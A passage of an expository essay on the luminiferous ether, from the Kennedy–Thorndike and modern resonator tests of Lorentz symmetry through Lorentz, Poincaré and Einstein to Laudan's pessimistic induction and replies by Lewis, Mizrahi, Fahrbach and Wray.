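In 1932 Kennedy and Edward Thorndike tested whether the time light takes to travel along an arm and back depends on the Earth's speed through the ether. If the arm along the wind shrinks by just enough to make the two journey times equal, each journey takes (2D/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²), by step 2 above. This time still depends on v, but an interferometer with equal arms, as in the original experiment, cannot detect that. If one arm is much longer than the other, the difference between the two times should change whenever the Earth's speed through the ether changes, as it would over a day and over a year.

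Kennedy and Thorndike gave their interferometer unequal arms and watched the fringes for months, but found no shift from the Earth's changing velocity. Shrinking arms alone therefore could not explain all the results. Anyone who wanted to keep a stationary ether also had to suppose that moving clocks run slow.

### Resonators and the present limits

Since the late twentieth century, physicists have mostly compared the frequencies of two resonators set at right angles instead of watching interference fringes. A resonator is a cavity in which waves travel back and forth or in circles, and its frequency depends on its size and on the speed of light inside it. If the speed of light depends on direction, the difference between the two frequencies should vary as the apparatus turns. *Michelson-Morley Experiments* (2024), which defends the minority view that small leftover effects in such experiments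 are real, explains that the aim is the same as in 1887. Both methods can measure only the average speed of light over a round trip.

One of the most precise tests took place in Berlin, where vibration had kept Michelson from taking measurements. In *Direct Terrestrial Test of Lorentz Symmetry in Electrodynamics to 10^-18*, Nagel, Parker and colleagues (2014) report using liquid helium to cool two sapphire cylinders, each about 5 centimetres across, to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Microwaves circled inside each cylinder at a frequency of nearly 13 billion cycles per second. The team turned the apparatus once every 100 seconds and collected data for a year. The measured variation in relative frequency with direction was (9.2 ± 10.7) × 10⁻¹⁹, with 95 per cent confidence, which is consistent with zero.

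The raw data contained a variation about eight times larger, in time with the turntable's rotation. The team attributed most of it to the Earth's magnetic field acting on impurities in the sapphire and on the electronics. They could not distinguish this from a real effect using the turntable's rotation alone, so they based their limit on how the variation changed over the day and the year. It would change on those timescales if the speed of light depended on a direction fixed in space.

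The largest interferometers now in use were built to detect gravitational waves, but they share Michelson's basic design. In *Searching for photon-sector Lorentz violation using gravitational-wave detectors* (2016), Kostelecký, Melissinos and Mewes used preliminary data from one of the LIGO detectors in the United States, whose arms are 4 kilometres long. Because the arms cannot turn, the physicists relied on the Earth's rotation and looked for daily and yearly changes. They saw the effects of the tides and a daily signal they attributed to human activity. They also found an unexplained peak that repeated about twice a year, which they thought might come from the instrument. Their limits on Lorentz violation were about ten thousand times stricter than those from laboratory experiments, though the unexplained peak and the preliminary data are reasons for some caution.

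*Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (2025) puts the strictest limits from resonator experiments at between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁸ of the speed of light. By the reasoning of 1887, a difference of 10⁻¹⁷ between directions in an empty resonator would correspond to an ether wind at walking pace, about 1.3 metres per second.

Physicists now run these experiments to test Lorentz symmetry rather than to find the ether. Lorentz symmetry is the principle that the laws of physics do not depend on a laboratory's orientation or constant velocity, and some proposed theories of gravity and quantum mechanics would allow small violations of it. *Data Tables for Lorentz and CPT Violation* (Kostelecký and Russell, 2008) lists the results. Its January 2026 update covers work up to the end of 2025 and reports no confirmed violation, although a few measurements show weak signs of one. Such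 results rule out any ether whose wind noticeably changes the speed of light, but not the undetectable ether of Lorentz's final theory.

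## How physicists gave up the ether, 1889 to the 1920s

Physicists kept the ether after Michelson and Morley failed to find an ether wind. Over the next two decades, several of them worked out what else would have to be true if the ether existed but experiments could not reveal the wind. The resulting theory contained most of the equations of special relativity, but its ether had no detectable effect.

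### A contraction to cancel the wind

In 1889 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald suggested, in a short letter to the journal *Science*, that bodies change their dimensions slightly when they move through the ether. Hendrik Lorentz had the same idea independently in 1892. Suppose that the interferometer arm pointing along the wind shrinks from its normal length D to

D√(1 − v²/c²),

where v is its speed through the ether and c is the speed of light. Light then takes exactly as long to go along this arm and back as it does along the other arm, so the fringes stay where they are.

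In *Michelson's Interference Experiment* (1895), Lorentz calculated that at the Earth's orbital speed the contraction would shorten the Earth's diameter by about 6.5 centimetres and a metre rod by five millionths of a millimetre. A ruler could not reveal it, because the ruler would shrink too. Lorentz thought that only an interference method was sensitive enough, and using one would mean repeating Michelson's experiment.

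Both men had a physical reason for the proposal. The shape of a solid depends on the forces between its molecules, and physicists knew that motion through the ether should alter electric forces. FitzGerald thought it "not improbable" that molecular forces would change too. Lorentz calculated that a group of electric charges in equilibrium would become shorter by exactly the factor √(1 − v²/c²) when it moved. He admitted he had no reason to apply the same law to molecules, and electric forces alone cannot hold a solid together.

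Brown, in *The origins of length contraction*, corrects the usual story by pointing out that the Michelson–Morley experiment required only a change in the ratio of a body's length to its width. Bodies growing wider would have explained the result equally well. Lorentz said so, and FitzGerald may have thought the same. FitzGerald told Lorentz in 1894 that people in his part of the world had "rather laughed at" the idea, and the physicist Richard Glazebrook later regretted having thought it "the brilliant baseless guess of an Irish genius".

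### Local time and the Lorentz transformations

The contraction was one part of a larger theory, which *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Janssen and Stachel, 2004) traces in detail. Lorentz's ether never moved, even inside matter, and it interacted with matter only through tiny charged particles, later called electrons. When light enters flowing water, it makes these particles vibrate and send out waves of their own. Lorentz showed in 1892 that the combined wave travels at the speed given by Fresnel's drag formula. Because the water carries the waves along to some extent without carrying any ether, physicists no longer needed a separate ether for each colour.

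In 1895 Lorentz explained why all the less sensitive optical experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion. He introduced a quantity he called local time,

t′ = t − vx/c²,

where t is the true time and x is the distance along the direction of motion. For two places on opposite sides of the Earth, the local times differ by at most about four millionths of a second. When Lorentz wrote his equations for a moving laboratory in terms of local time, they took almost the same form as the equations for a laboratory at rest in the ether. He regarded local time as a mathematical device.

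By 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had realised that moving clocks would show local time. Suppose two observers, one behind the other, move through the ether at speed v and are a distance x apart. The rear observer sends a flash of light to the front one to synchronise their clocks. They believe they are at rest, so they allow x/c for the journey. But the front observer is moving away from the flash, so it takes x/(c − v), or very nearly x/c + vx/c². The front clock is therefore slow by vx/c², which is the difference in local time.

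More sensitive experiments soon put the contraction under strain. Lord Rayleigh in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904 looked for signs that it made transparent bodies split light in two, as glass does under pressure, but found none. In 1903 Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble hung a charged capacitor from a fine wire to see whether the ether wind would twist it, and it did not turn. Lorentz had by then worked out exact versions of his equations, which he published in their developed form in *Electromagnetic Phenomena in a System Moving with Any Velocity Smaller than That of Light* (1904). In modern notation they are

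x′ = γ(x − vt), y′ = y, z′ = z, t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

To explain why no experiment revealed the ether, Lorentz now had to assume, in addition to a contraction, that vibrations in moving bodies slowed down and that every force and mass depended in a particular way on speed through the ether.

Poincaré (1906), in *On the dynamics of the electron*, named these equations the Lorentz transformations and corrected Lorentz's treatment of electric charge. He also added a pressure to stop Lorentz's electron from flying apart. He proposed as a general law, the "Postulate of Relativity", that no experiment can detect absolute motion, and worked out what gravity would have to be like to obey it. He still wrote of the ether, and suggested that if gravity travels at the speed of light, this must be because of something the ether does. He also considered that the speed of light might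 appear in every law because of the way people measure lengths. In that case, he thought, someone might one day overturn Lorentz's theory as Copernicus had overturned Ptolemy's.

### Whether the contraction was ad hoc

Philosophers call a hypothesis ad hoc if its only purpose is to rescue a theory from a failed prediction, especially if nobody can test it in any other way. Karl Popper called the contraction hypothesis ad hoc. Poincaré had similarly objected in 1900 that Michelson's result had required a new hypothesis and that the next new fact might require another. Lorentz accepted the criticism and gave it as one reason for his 1904 paper.

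Giovanelli recounts in *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction* that Adolf Grünbaum defended the contraction against Popper in the 1950s. Grünbaum argued that the contraction by itself had failed a separate test, the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment of 1932. Worrall agrees that the contraction is a poor example of an untestable hypothesis, and Brown thinks the argument from molecular forces made it less arbitrary than critics suggest.

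Grünbaum is right that the contraction was testable, but the complaint is stronger against Lorentz's 1904 theory, which Lorentz designed so that experiments would not detect motion through the ether. That theory did make a new prediction about how an electron's mass increases with speed. Walter Kaufmann's early measurements seemed to count against it, but by the 1910s physicists agreed that the best results supported Lorentz's formula. Special relativity gives the same formula, however, so this success did not support the ether.

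### Einstein's two postulates

Albert Einstein was working at the patent office in Bern when he reached the same transformations by another route. Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, began with a magnet and a conductor such as a coil of wire. The same current flows whether the magnet moves past the coil or the coil moves past the magnet. Physicists nevertheless explained the two cases differently, because they thought a moving magnet created an electric field around it and a stationary one did not. Einstein suspected that only the relative motion mattered. He adopted two postulates:

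1. The laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity relative to one another.
2. Light in empty space always travels at the speed c, whatever the motion of its source.

These seem to conflict, because an observer who chases a flash of light should find it moving away more slowly. Einstein answered that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. He set clocks by light signals, much as Poincaré had, but did not assume that one set of clocks showed the true time.

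A shorter derivation than Einstein's own shows how the transformations follow:

1. Two observers pass each other at speed v and start their clocks at that moment. One assigns an event the position x and time t, and the other assigns it x′ and t′. Everyday reasoning gives x′ = x − vt. Allow for an unknown factor γ, so that x′ = γ(x − vt).
2. By the first postulate, the same rule must work in reverse, so x = γ(x′ + vt′).
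3. A flash of light leaves as the observers pass. By the second postulate both find that it travels at c, so for the flash x = ct and x′ = ct′.
4. Substituting these gives ct′ = γ(c − v)t and ct = γ(c + v)t′. Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling the times gives c² = γ²(c² − v²), so γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).
5. Combining the equations in steps 1 and 2 then gives t′ = γ(t − vx/c²).

Lorentz had needed a theory of electrons and several assumptions about matter to explain the contraction. In Einstein's theory it follows from the fact that observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time. To measure a moving rod, an observer must note where both ends are at the same moment, but someone moving with the rod will say that the observer noted them at different moments. Einstein wrote that the ether would prove "superfluous", since his theory did not need a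 space at absolute rest, but he did not argue that the ether does not exist.

It is uncertain how much Michelson and Morley's result influenced Einstein. His paper mentions "unsuccessful attempts" to detect the Earth's motion relative to the light medium, but does not name Michelson. In a 1955 letter, quoted in the editors' notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in his collected papers, he said that in 1905 he had known Lorentz's work of 1895 but not what came later. The 1895 work discusses the experiment at some length, so Einstein had very probably read about it. Norton's *Einstein for Everyone* reports that Einstein reckoned the theory had taken him seven years or more, and that his paper gave the magnet and coil more prominence than any search for an ether wind. The experiment was probably one of several considerations.

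Giacomini points out that in 1905 a journal in Bern's university library carried a summary of Lorentz's 1904 results. Einstein could therefore have seen them, but this doesn't show that he did.

### Fresnel's formula without an ether

Special relativity also explained Fresnel's formula for the speed of light in flowing water, the best-confirmed prediction that physicists had drawn from a moving ether. In 1907 the German physicist Max Laue showed that the formula follows from the way velocities combine in Einstein's theory.

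1. Suppose that something moves at speed w inside a train, and that the train moves at speed v in the same direction. Everyday reasoning gives a total of w + v. The Lorentz transformations instead give (w + v)/(1 + wv/c²), because the observers on the train and on the ground disagree about both distances and times.
2. In water at rest, light travels at c/n, where n is the water's refractive index. An observer moving with a stream of water finds the same speed, by the first postulate.
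3. An observer on the bank, past whom the water flows at speed v, therefore finds a speed of (c/n + v)/(1 + v/cn).
4. Since v is far smaller than c, dividing by 1 + v/cn is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − v/cn. The result is c/n + v − v/n² − v²/cn.
5. The last term is negligible, which leaves c/n + v(1 − 1/n²). This is Fresnel's formula.

For water flowing at 7 metres per second, light gains about 3.1 metres per second. The term dropped in step 5 is about a ten-millionth of a metre per second.

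In *Die Mitführung des Lichtes durch bewegte Körper nach dem Relativitätsprinzip*, Laue wrote that the water carries the light along completely, and that the light's gain in speed looks partial only because velocities do not simply add. Physicists therefore no longer had to imagine an ether that passes through bodies without sharing their motion. His calculation is mathematically equivalent to one that Lorentz had made with local time in 1895, and Janssen and Stachel note that even Einstein at first missed the connection.

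Between 1818 and 1907, physicists explained the same formula by denser ether inside glass and water, by vibrating electrons in an ether at rest, and by the relation between two observers' clocks and rulers. Fizeau's measurement was good evidence for the formula but could not establish which explanation was right.

### Two theories with the same predictions

Lorentz's theory, as corrected by Poincaré, makes the same predictions as special relativity if every law of nature obeys the Lorentz transformations. Suppose two spaceships pass each other at 60 per cent of the speed of light. Each crew measures the other ship as 20 per cent shorter than it would be at rest. Einstein's theory treats both measurements alike. In Lorentz's theory, if the first ship is at rest in the ether, only the second has really shrunk. The second crew still measures the first ship as shorter because the crew's own rulers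 have shrunk and its clocks, which were synchronised with light signals, are set wrongly. Neither crew can tell which ship is at rest in the ether.

Most physicists nevertheless came to prefer Einstein's theory. In *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, Janssen argues that the two theories are best understood as competing interpretations of one mathematical fact, that the laws keep their form under the Lorentz transformations. For Lorentz, the laws of electricity happened to have this property, and he had to assume that the forces holding matter together had it too. In Einstein's theory all the laws share it because it belongs to space and time. The forces later discovered inside the atomic nucleus also obeyed the Lorentz transformations, which Einstein's theory required but Lorentz's had to add as a further assumption. Einstein's theory leaves one fact unexplained, the structure of space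 and time, as a defender of Lorentz can point out, but Lorentz's needs a separate coincidence for each kind of force.

This argument is about which theory explains more, and some philosophers want a firmer basis for choosing. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, such considerations cannot settle the choice objectively, but empirical evidence can, even though the theories make the same predictions.

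Giving up the ether was one way to account for the experiments without an ether wind. The German physicist Emil Cohn had already found another by 1904, with a theory that measured all motion relative to the stars. It fitted both Fizeau's result and Michelson and Morley's, but it implied that light in a moving substance could sometimes travel faster than c in both directions. Physicists lost interest in it after Einstein's paper appeared in 1905.

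### Those who kept the ether

Lorentz used Einstein's interpretation in his lectures from 1906, but he believed in the ether and in a true time until he died in 1928. He found it hard to imagine an electromagnetic field without something to carry it. Oliver Lodge, at whose house in Liverpool FitzGerald had first proposed the contraction, was still defending the ether in the 1930s. *Toward a Rethinking of the Relativity Revolution*, a conference abstract, dates the final triumph of Einstein's approach to the early 1930s. A few physicists and philosophers still defend versions of Lorentz's view.

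By then the ether had lost most of the properties that once made it seem a substance. Fresnel's ether had density and moved with glass, and the elastic-solid ether had rigidity. Lorentz made the ether fit the experiments, but his ether could not move and nothing could push it, which made it easier to discard. Janssen and Stachel quote the historian Sesmat, who remarked in 1937 that only an ether so completely immobile could come to seem devoid of physical reality.

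Einstein brought the word back in 1920, in a lecture at Leiden. In general relativity, his theory of gravity, space and time have a structure that varies from place to place and affects how bodies move and clocks run. Einstein said that one could call this structure an ether, provided that nobody thought of it as made of parts that could move or be at rest. Such an ether could have no wind, which is what Michelson had tried to measure. It fills all space, as the old ether did, and it affects light, but it is not a material whose vibrations are light. Whether nineteenth-century physicists had been referring to this structure all along depends on how much of their description it has to fit.

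### Why the ether lasted so long

In *Taking up Space*, Votsis offers two explanations for why the ether lasted so long. One is conservatism, since even original thinkers took over ideas from their predecessors. The other is that the ether was a useful placeholder. Scientists often have reason to think that a group of phenomena has a hidden common cause before they know what the cause is. Naming it lets them propose details, which make experiments possible. For example, Michelson could look for an ether wind only because Fresnel had specified an ether at rest.

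Votsis draws four lessons for choosing between theories. Scientists should not reject hidden entities before the theories about them have had time to mature. The most successful theories may still be very far from the whole truth. Some parts of these successful theories will need replacing. A new theory should recover whatever its predecessor got right, as special relativity recovers Fresnel's formula.

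The first lesson is the most debatable. Votsis applies it to the strings of present-day physics, but gives no test for when a theory is mature enough to judge. A placeholder can also be too easy to keep. Votsis repeats Joseph Priestley's remark that, because such an agent is invisible, "every philosopher is at liberty to make it whatever he pleases". Votsis counts Aristotle's heavenly element, Descartes's whirling particles and Fresnel's elastic medium as versions of one ether, so what lasted for two thousand years was partly just the name. The nineteenth-century luminiferous ether did not last as long, and it was most useful while its supporters were willing to say how it moved.

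## Laudan's argument from successful but false theories, and its critics

In the 1890s, while Lorentz was trying to explain why nobody could detect the ether wind, writers in Paris were asking whether any scientific theory lasts. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière had wondered in 1889 whether natural selection would soon be as forgotten as Descartes's whirling particles. Leo Tolstoy generalized the argument in 1893, writing that unless the nineteenth century was an exception, later generations would regard some of its science much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism. In 1895 Brunetière announced that science was at least partly bankrupt, and people came to call the dispute the "bankruptcy of science" debate.

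The scientists who replied mostly defended science by claiming less for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physiologist Charles Richet answered that scientists study phenomena and had never promised to reveal the inner nature of things. He also found reason for optimism in history. In 1823 two researchers had thought it almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but chemists isolated and analysed it within forty years. Berthelot, who opposed atomism, also held that the aim of science is only to find laws connecting facts. Poincaré claimed more in 1900, arguing that theories also reveal relations between unobserved things, and that these relations survive when a theory is abandoned.

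Ludwig Boltzmann, whose theory of gases depended on atoms, had to answer physicists who wanted to keep the equations and discard the hypotheses behind them. One of their reasons was that physicists kept replacing old hypotheses with totally different ones. Boltzmann replied in 1901 that the same reasoning counted against the equations too, unless they had survived every change of theory. He also thought that nobody could construct the equations without assumptions about atoms.

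Experiments ended the dispute over atoms within about a decade. Jean Perrin suspended tiny grains of resin in water and measured how quickly they thinned out with height, as the air does. From this he calculated how many molecules a standard quantity of gas contains. Calculations based on the jittering of the grains, the blue of the sky and the radioactivity of radium gave similar values. The results ranged from about 6 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Perrin's methods agreed on the number of molecules, whose existence was in doubt, whereas Maxwell's electrical and optical measurements had agreed on the speed of light waves, not on a property of the ether itself such as its density.

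Someone in 1895 who reasoned only from the record of discarded theories would have doubted both the ether and atoms, and would have been wrong about atoms.

### Putnam's "disastrous" induction

Philosophers returned to the argument in the 1970s. Mary Hesse proposed a "principle of no privilege", by which present theories are as liable to radical change as past ones were. In 1978 Putnam argued that if no term in the science of more than fifty years ago had referred to anything, then by induction the terms scientists use today would not refer either. He called this induction disastrous and raised it as a threat that realists had to avert.

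Putnam tried to avoid the induction with the causal theory of reference, which holds that a scientific term refers to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce it, even if they describe that cause badly, as Bohr did with the electron. But almost every phenomenon has some cause, so almost every term would refer. Even "phlogiston" might refer to oxygen, and "ether" to the electromagnetic field. In this simple form, the theory lets a realist avoid the induction but makes reference too easy to be worth much.

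### Laudan's paper of 1981

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attacked a group of claims that he attributed mainly to Putnam, Boyd and William Newton-Smith:

1. Theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and later ones are closer to the truth than earlier ones.
2. The terms of these theories refer to real things.
3. Later theories preserve the entities and relations of earlier ones, which become limiting cases.
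4. New theories explain why their predecessors succeeded.
5. The first four claims explain the success of science, so that success confirms them.

Laudan argued that referring to real things is neither necessary nor sufficient for a theory's success. A theory about real things can fail for a long time, because most of its claims about them may be false. Eighteenth-century atomic theories of chemistry did so badly that most chemists gave them up, and Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move was unsuccessful for some thirty years. Nineteenth-century ether theories, meanwhile, were more successful than the atomic theories of the same period. Laudan wrote "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" about the ether theory's prediction of a bright spot in the shadow of a disc.

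A realist could claim only that at least some central terms of a successful theory refer to real things. Laudan thought this conceded too much. Realists had argued that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including its deepest claims about unobservable things. If tests support only certain parts, a highly successful theory may still be wrong about its central entity. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos later accepted this consequence and tried to identify which parts the tests support.

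Approximate truth gave realists no easier route, in Laudan's view. Nobody had defined it well enough to show that approximately true theories must succeed. Suppose that a theory counts as approximately true when it has more true consequences than false ones. Scientists test only a few of the consequences, and those few might all be false. Nor does success show that a theory is approximately true, because a theory can't be close to the truth if its central term refers to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes could be approximately true. Laudan then listed twelve theories that had once been successful but whose central terms, by present standards, did not refer:

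- in astronomy and mechanics, the crystalline spheres and circular inertia;
- in medicine and biology, the four humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation;
- in geology, the catastrophes that included Noah's flood;
- in chemistry, phlogiston;
- in the study of heat, caloric and the vibratory theory;
- in electricity and optics, the effluvia that supposedly caused static electricity, the electromagnetic ether and the optical ether.

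Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen once successful theories whose terms mostly do not. Later writers have often quoted this six-to-one ratio, but it was a guess, which he introduced with "I daresay" and did not support with a count.

The list is also uneven. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it explained a wide range of things and made some correct predictions, and he argued that a stricter standard would leave realists with little success to explain. Musgrave's standard of novel prediction would remove several entries, including humoral medicine, which made no prediction comparable to Poisson's bright spot. Phlogiston would narrowly stay because of Priestley's experiment with lead, and caloric would stay because of its prediction of the speed of sound. The ethers have the strongest claim to a place on the list,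 and realists can't dismiss them as products of an immature science, because Putnam had conceded that physics is mature if any science is. Timothy Lyons in 2002 and Peter Vickers in 2013 drew up new lists of false theories with impressive predictions. Vickers's list has twenty entries, including Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionised helium.

Laudan also denied that later theories usually contain earlier ones as limiting cases. An old theory can be a limiting case of a new one only if every quantity in it has a counterpart in the new one. The density of the ether has no counterpart in Einstein's mechanics, although Newton's momentum does. Relativity can therefore recover Fresnel's formula for light in moving water but not his explanation of it. Scientists also do not usually insist on such continuity. As far as Laudan knew, nobody had criticized the wave theory of light for abandoning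 the mechanisms of Newton's particle theory.

Laudan's last argument was that realism did not meet the realists' own standard for scientific theories. They expect such theories to make novel predictions, but they had devised realism to explain the success of science and could point to no novel prediction it had made. He concluded only that nobody had yet made the case for a defensible realism, and wrote that nothing in the paper ruled one out.

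### Two ways to read the argument

Philosophers have drawn two different arguments from Laudan's paper. One is an induction to the falsity of present theories:

1. Most successful theories of the past were false.
2. Present successful theories do not differ from them in any way that matters.
3. Therefore most present successful theories are probably false.

This argument requires knowing what proportion of successful past theories were false, and having a sample that is representative of theories in general. It also requires a way of counting theories, and it is unclear whether the ethers of Fresnel, Green, MacCullagh and Lorentz count as one failed theory or four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the induction ignores the evidence for present theories. Hardly anyone thinks that modern physiology is as doubtful as the theory of the four humours merely because both belong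 to the history of medicine.

The other argument is about what success can show. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets it out as follows:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable sign of truth.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Most past theories conflict with them, and so are false.
4. Many of those past theories were successful.
5. Therefore success is not a reliable sign of truth.

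Saatsi takes this to be Laudan's own argument, and the text supports that reading, since Laudan never concludes that present theories are false. His conclusion is that scientists are not justified in inferring a theory's truth from its success, which could hold even if every theory they now accept were true.

The second argument needs less historical evidence, though how much less depends on what realists claim. If they claim that every successful theory is approximately true, one counterexample refutes them. Lyons argues roughly this, and adds that each counterexample would be one of the miracles that realists say do not happen. But most realists claim only a strong tendency. Moti Mizrahi compares it to the link between being a bird and flying, which holds even though kiwis can't fly. Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, allows that realism is compatible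 with one or two exceptions, but not with a significant proportion of false theories among the successful ones. To refute this more sensible realism, the critic has to show that exceptions are common, which brings back the problem of counting.

Marc Lange found another weakness in the first argument, which Saatsi explains using the example of a company's board. If you join a board of ten directors and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years, you might conclude that most of the present directors will soon be gone. But nine of them may have served throughout, while 240 people passed through the tenth seat. A long list of discarded theories could likewise come from a few unstable fields. Fahrbach (2009) points out in *How the growth of science ends theory change* that Laudan's examples don't fit this explanation very well, because they come from physics, chemistry, astronomy,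 geology and other sciences. The objection also doesn't affect the second argument, which involves no prediction about which theories scientists will replace.

### Peter Lewis and the base rate

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that even a long list of successful but false theories would not show that success is a poor test for truth. Suppose that only 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 per cent of false theories succeed anyway. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true, and all 20 succeed. Of the 980 false ones, 49 succeed. That makes 69 successful theories, and the probability that any one of them is true is

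20/69 ≈ 0.29.

Most successful theories are then false, yet success is a good test. It passes every true theory and rejects nineteen false ones out of twenty. As with the no-miracles argument, the result depends on how common true theories are:

| Share of all theories that are true | True and successful, per 1,000 | False and successful, per 1,000 | Probability that a successful theory is true |
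|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 20 | 49 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 45 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 25 | 0.95 |

Even Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to each successful true one is compatible with success being a good test of truth. If 1 theory in 121 is true, there are 120 false theories for each true one. If every true theory succeeds but only 5 per cent of false ones do, six false theories succeed for each true one. A realist can therefore accept Laudan's list and say that true theories used to be scarce.

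This reply is less helpful to someone deciding what to believe. A physicist of 1840 who knew that only 1 theory in 50 was true should have thought any given successful theory probably false, however good the test. To trust today's successful theories, a realist needs grounds for thinking that truth has become more common. Lewis found them in the claim that most present theories succeed. Let b be the proportion of theories that are true. With the error rates above, the proportion that succeed is

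b + 0.05(1 − b).

If 80 per cent of today's theories succeed, b must be about 0.79, and nearly 99 per cent of the successful ones are true. In the example with 1 true theory in 50, fewer than 7 per cent of theories would succeed. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. But they first measure the test's error rates on people whose condition they already know. Nobody can do that for theories about unobservable things without assuming that some such theories are true.

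Saatsi objects that nobody can say which false and unsuccessful theories belong in the calculation, which might include only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything in the journals. If 49 false theories were successful out of 980, success was a misleading sign of truth for 5 per cent of the false theories, but if historians count only 98 false theories, it was misleading for half of them. He also finds it incredible that most present theories are successful in the demanding sense that realists intend, and suggests that a glance through a journal of mathematical physics would show otherwise.

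Realists who use Lewis's objection must also answer the base-rate objection to the no-miracles argument. Colin Howson made this objection in 2000, and Psillos answered with cases in which people may properly ignore base rates. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, finds Psillos's answer inadequate. Realists could present the no-miracles argument as an inference to the best explanation instead of a calculation, but Dyck argues that this would make it harder to counter the pessimistic induction.

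The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. Lewis asks how often success misleads, while a believer wants to know how probable a given theory is. Statisticians have a similar dispute about whether low error rates are enough to support a hypothesis. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) reviews that dispute and concludes that one refined version of the base-rate charge rests on largely undefended assumptions about what people care about when they evaluate hypotheses.

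### Mizrahi's random samples

Mizrahi proposed replacing Laudan's chosen examples with random ones. In a 2013 study, he collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. Of these, about 72 per cent were theories that scientists still accept, 15 per cent were abandoned and 12 per cent were in dispute.

Brad Wray called this work preliminary, and Mizrahi responded with more samples. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, he searched Oxford dictionaries of physics and chemistry and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and again drew 40 at random. He classed 32 as accepted, five as debated and three as abandoned. The abandoned ones were the ether, absolute space and epigenesis, the idea that an embryo's parts form gradually.

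Random sampling removes the bias of choosing famous failures, but sampling from reference books introduces another. Dictionaries of physics and chemistry mostly explain what scientists now believe. A random sample from a chemical dictionary of the 1760s would also have consisted largely of things chemists then accepted, including phlogiston. Many of Mizrahi's 32 accepted posits also depend on one another, since atoms, ions, ion pairs, counterions, covalent bonds and polar bonds all belong to one theory of matter. His classifications are open to question too. He lists "jumping genes" as debated, although biologists have long accepted them.

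Mizrahi's two further searches, of journal articles in Springer's collection, are weaker evidence. He counted 32 current posits in 50 results from the life sciences and 42 in 50 from physics, and compared these totals with the twelve on Laudan's list and the twenty on Vickers's. But neither Laudan nor Vickers had tried to list every failure, so the lengths of their lists are little guide to how common failure is. Mizrahi also pointed out that phlogiston and caloric each lasted less than a century or so, while oxygen and molecules have lasted for more than two. Few of Laudan's defenders would deny that some posits are durable, as these examples show.

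Mizrahi is right that a dozen hand-picked cases can't support a ratio of six to one. But his own figures can't replace that ratio, because they count the posits scientists accept today, and the argument is about whether such acceptance is a good guide to truth.

A narrower induction might avoid some of these problems. Samuel Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* distinguishes arguments about science as a whole from arguments about one part of it, and applies the local kind to certain medical studies. Within a single kind of study, researchers can at least agree on what to count, then check how often later work overturned the results.

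### Fahrbach on the growth of science

Ludwig Fahrbach argued that Laudan's examples come from an unrepresentative period. The number of scientists and the number of journal articles have each doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. When a total doubles every 20 years, half of all the work ever done falls in the last 20 years and seven eighths in the last 60. Fahrbach estimated that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work had been done since 1950. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century before Fahrbach wrote, when only about 5 per cent of that work had been done. He claimed that practically all of the most successful theories have been entirely stable since 1950.

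Weighting theories by the amount of work makes a large difference. Suppose, as Laudan's ratio suggests, that six in seven successful theories from before 1950 were false, but that scientists have discarded only 4 per cent of those proposed since. If the earlier theories make up a fifth of the total, the overall share of failures is

(6/7 × 0.2) + (0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.20,

or one theory in five. The calculation assumes that theories multiply as fast as articles do. Florian Müller doubts that progress keeps pace with publication, since it usually takes much more work to advance a mature science than to establish its basic results.

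Wray replied that scientists could have reasoned the same way long ago. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, the last 60 years always contain about seven eighths of all the work done so far. A physicist in 1890 could therefore have said that scientists had done most of their work since 1830, and that none of it had overturned the wave theory of light, with its ether. Fifteen years later, Einstein's special theory of relativity did without the ether. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Wray (2018) says that Fahrbach tacitly claims a privilege for present theories that earlier ones lacked.

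Fahrbach accepts that he needs such a privilege and tries to justify it. In his later paper, he argues that today's best theories have passed far more tests, and far better ones, than any theory that scientists have refuted. He says that theories such as the atomic theory of matter and the germ theory of disease have become much more successful in recent decades, while the refuted theories had at best moderate success. If so, the physicist of 1890 had weaker grounds for believing in the ether than we have for our best theories, and the ether's failure is little reason to doubt them.

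The ether is the hardest case for this reply because the bright spot and Hertz's waves seem to be more than moderate successes, although physicists today have many more tests, and more precise ones. Fahrbach is more convincing when he denies that all periods are alike. Wray shows that long stability and a great deal of recent work are not enough to establish a theory, but not that general relativity is as likely to be abandoned as the crystalline spheres were, since the evidence for the two is so different. Seungbae Park makes the related objection that if each discarded theory makes the next more likely to fail, as the pessimists hold, the newest theories should be the most doubtful, even though they usually have the most evidence.

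### Kyle Stanford and unconceived alternatives

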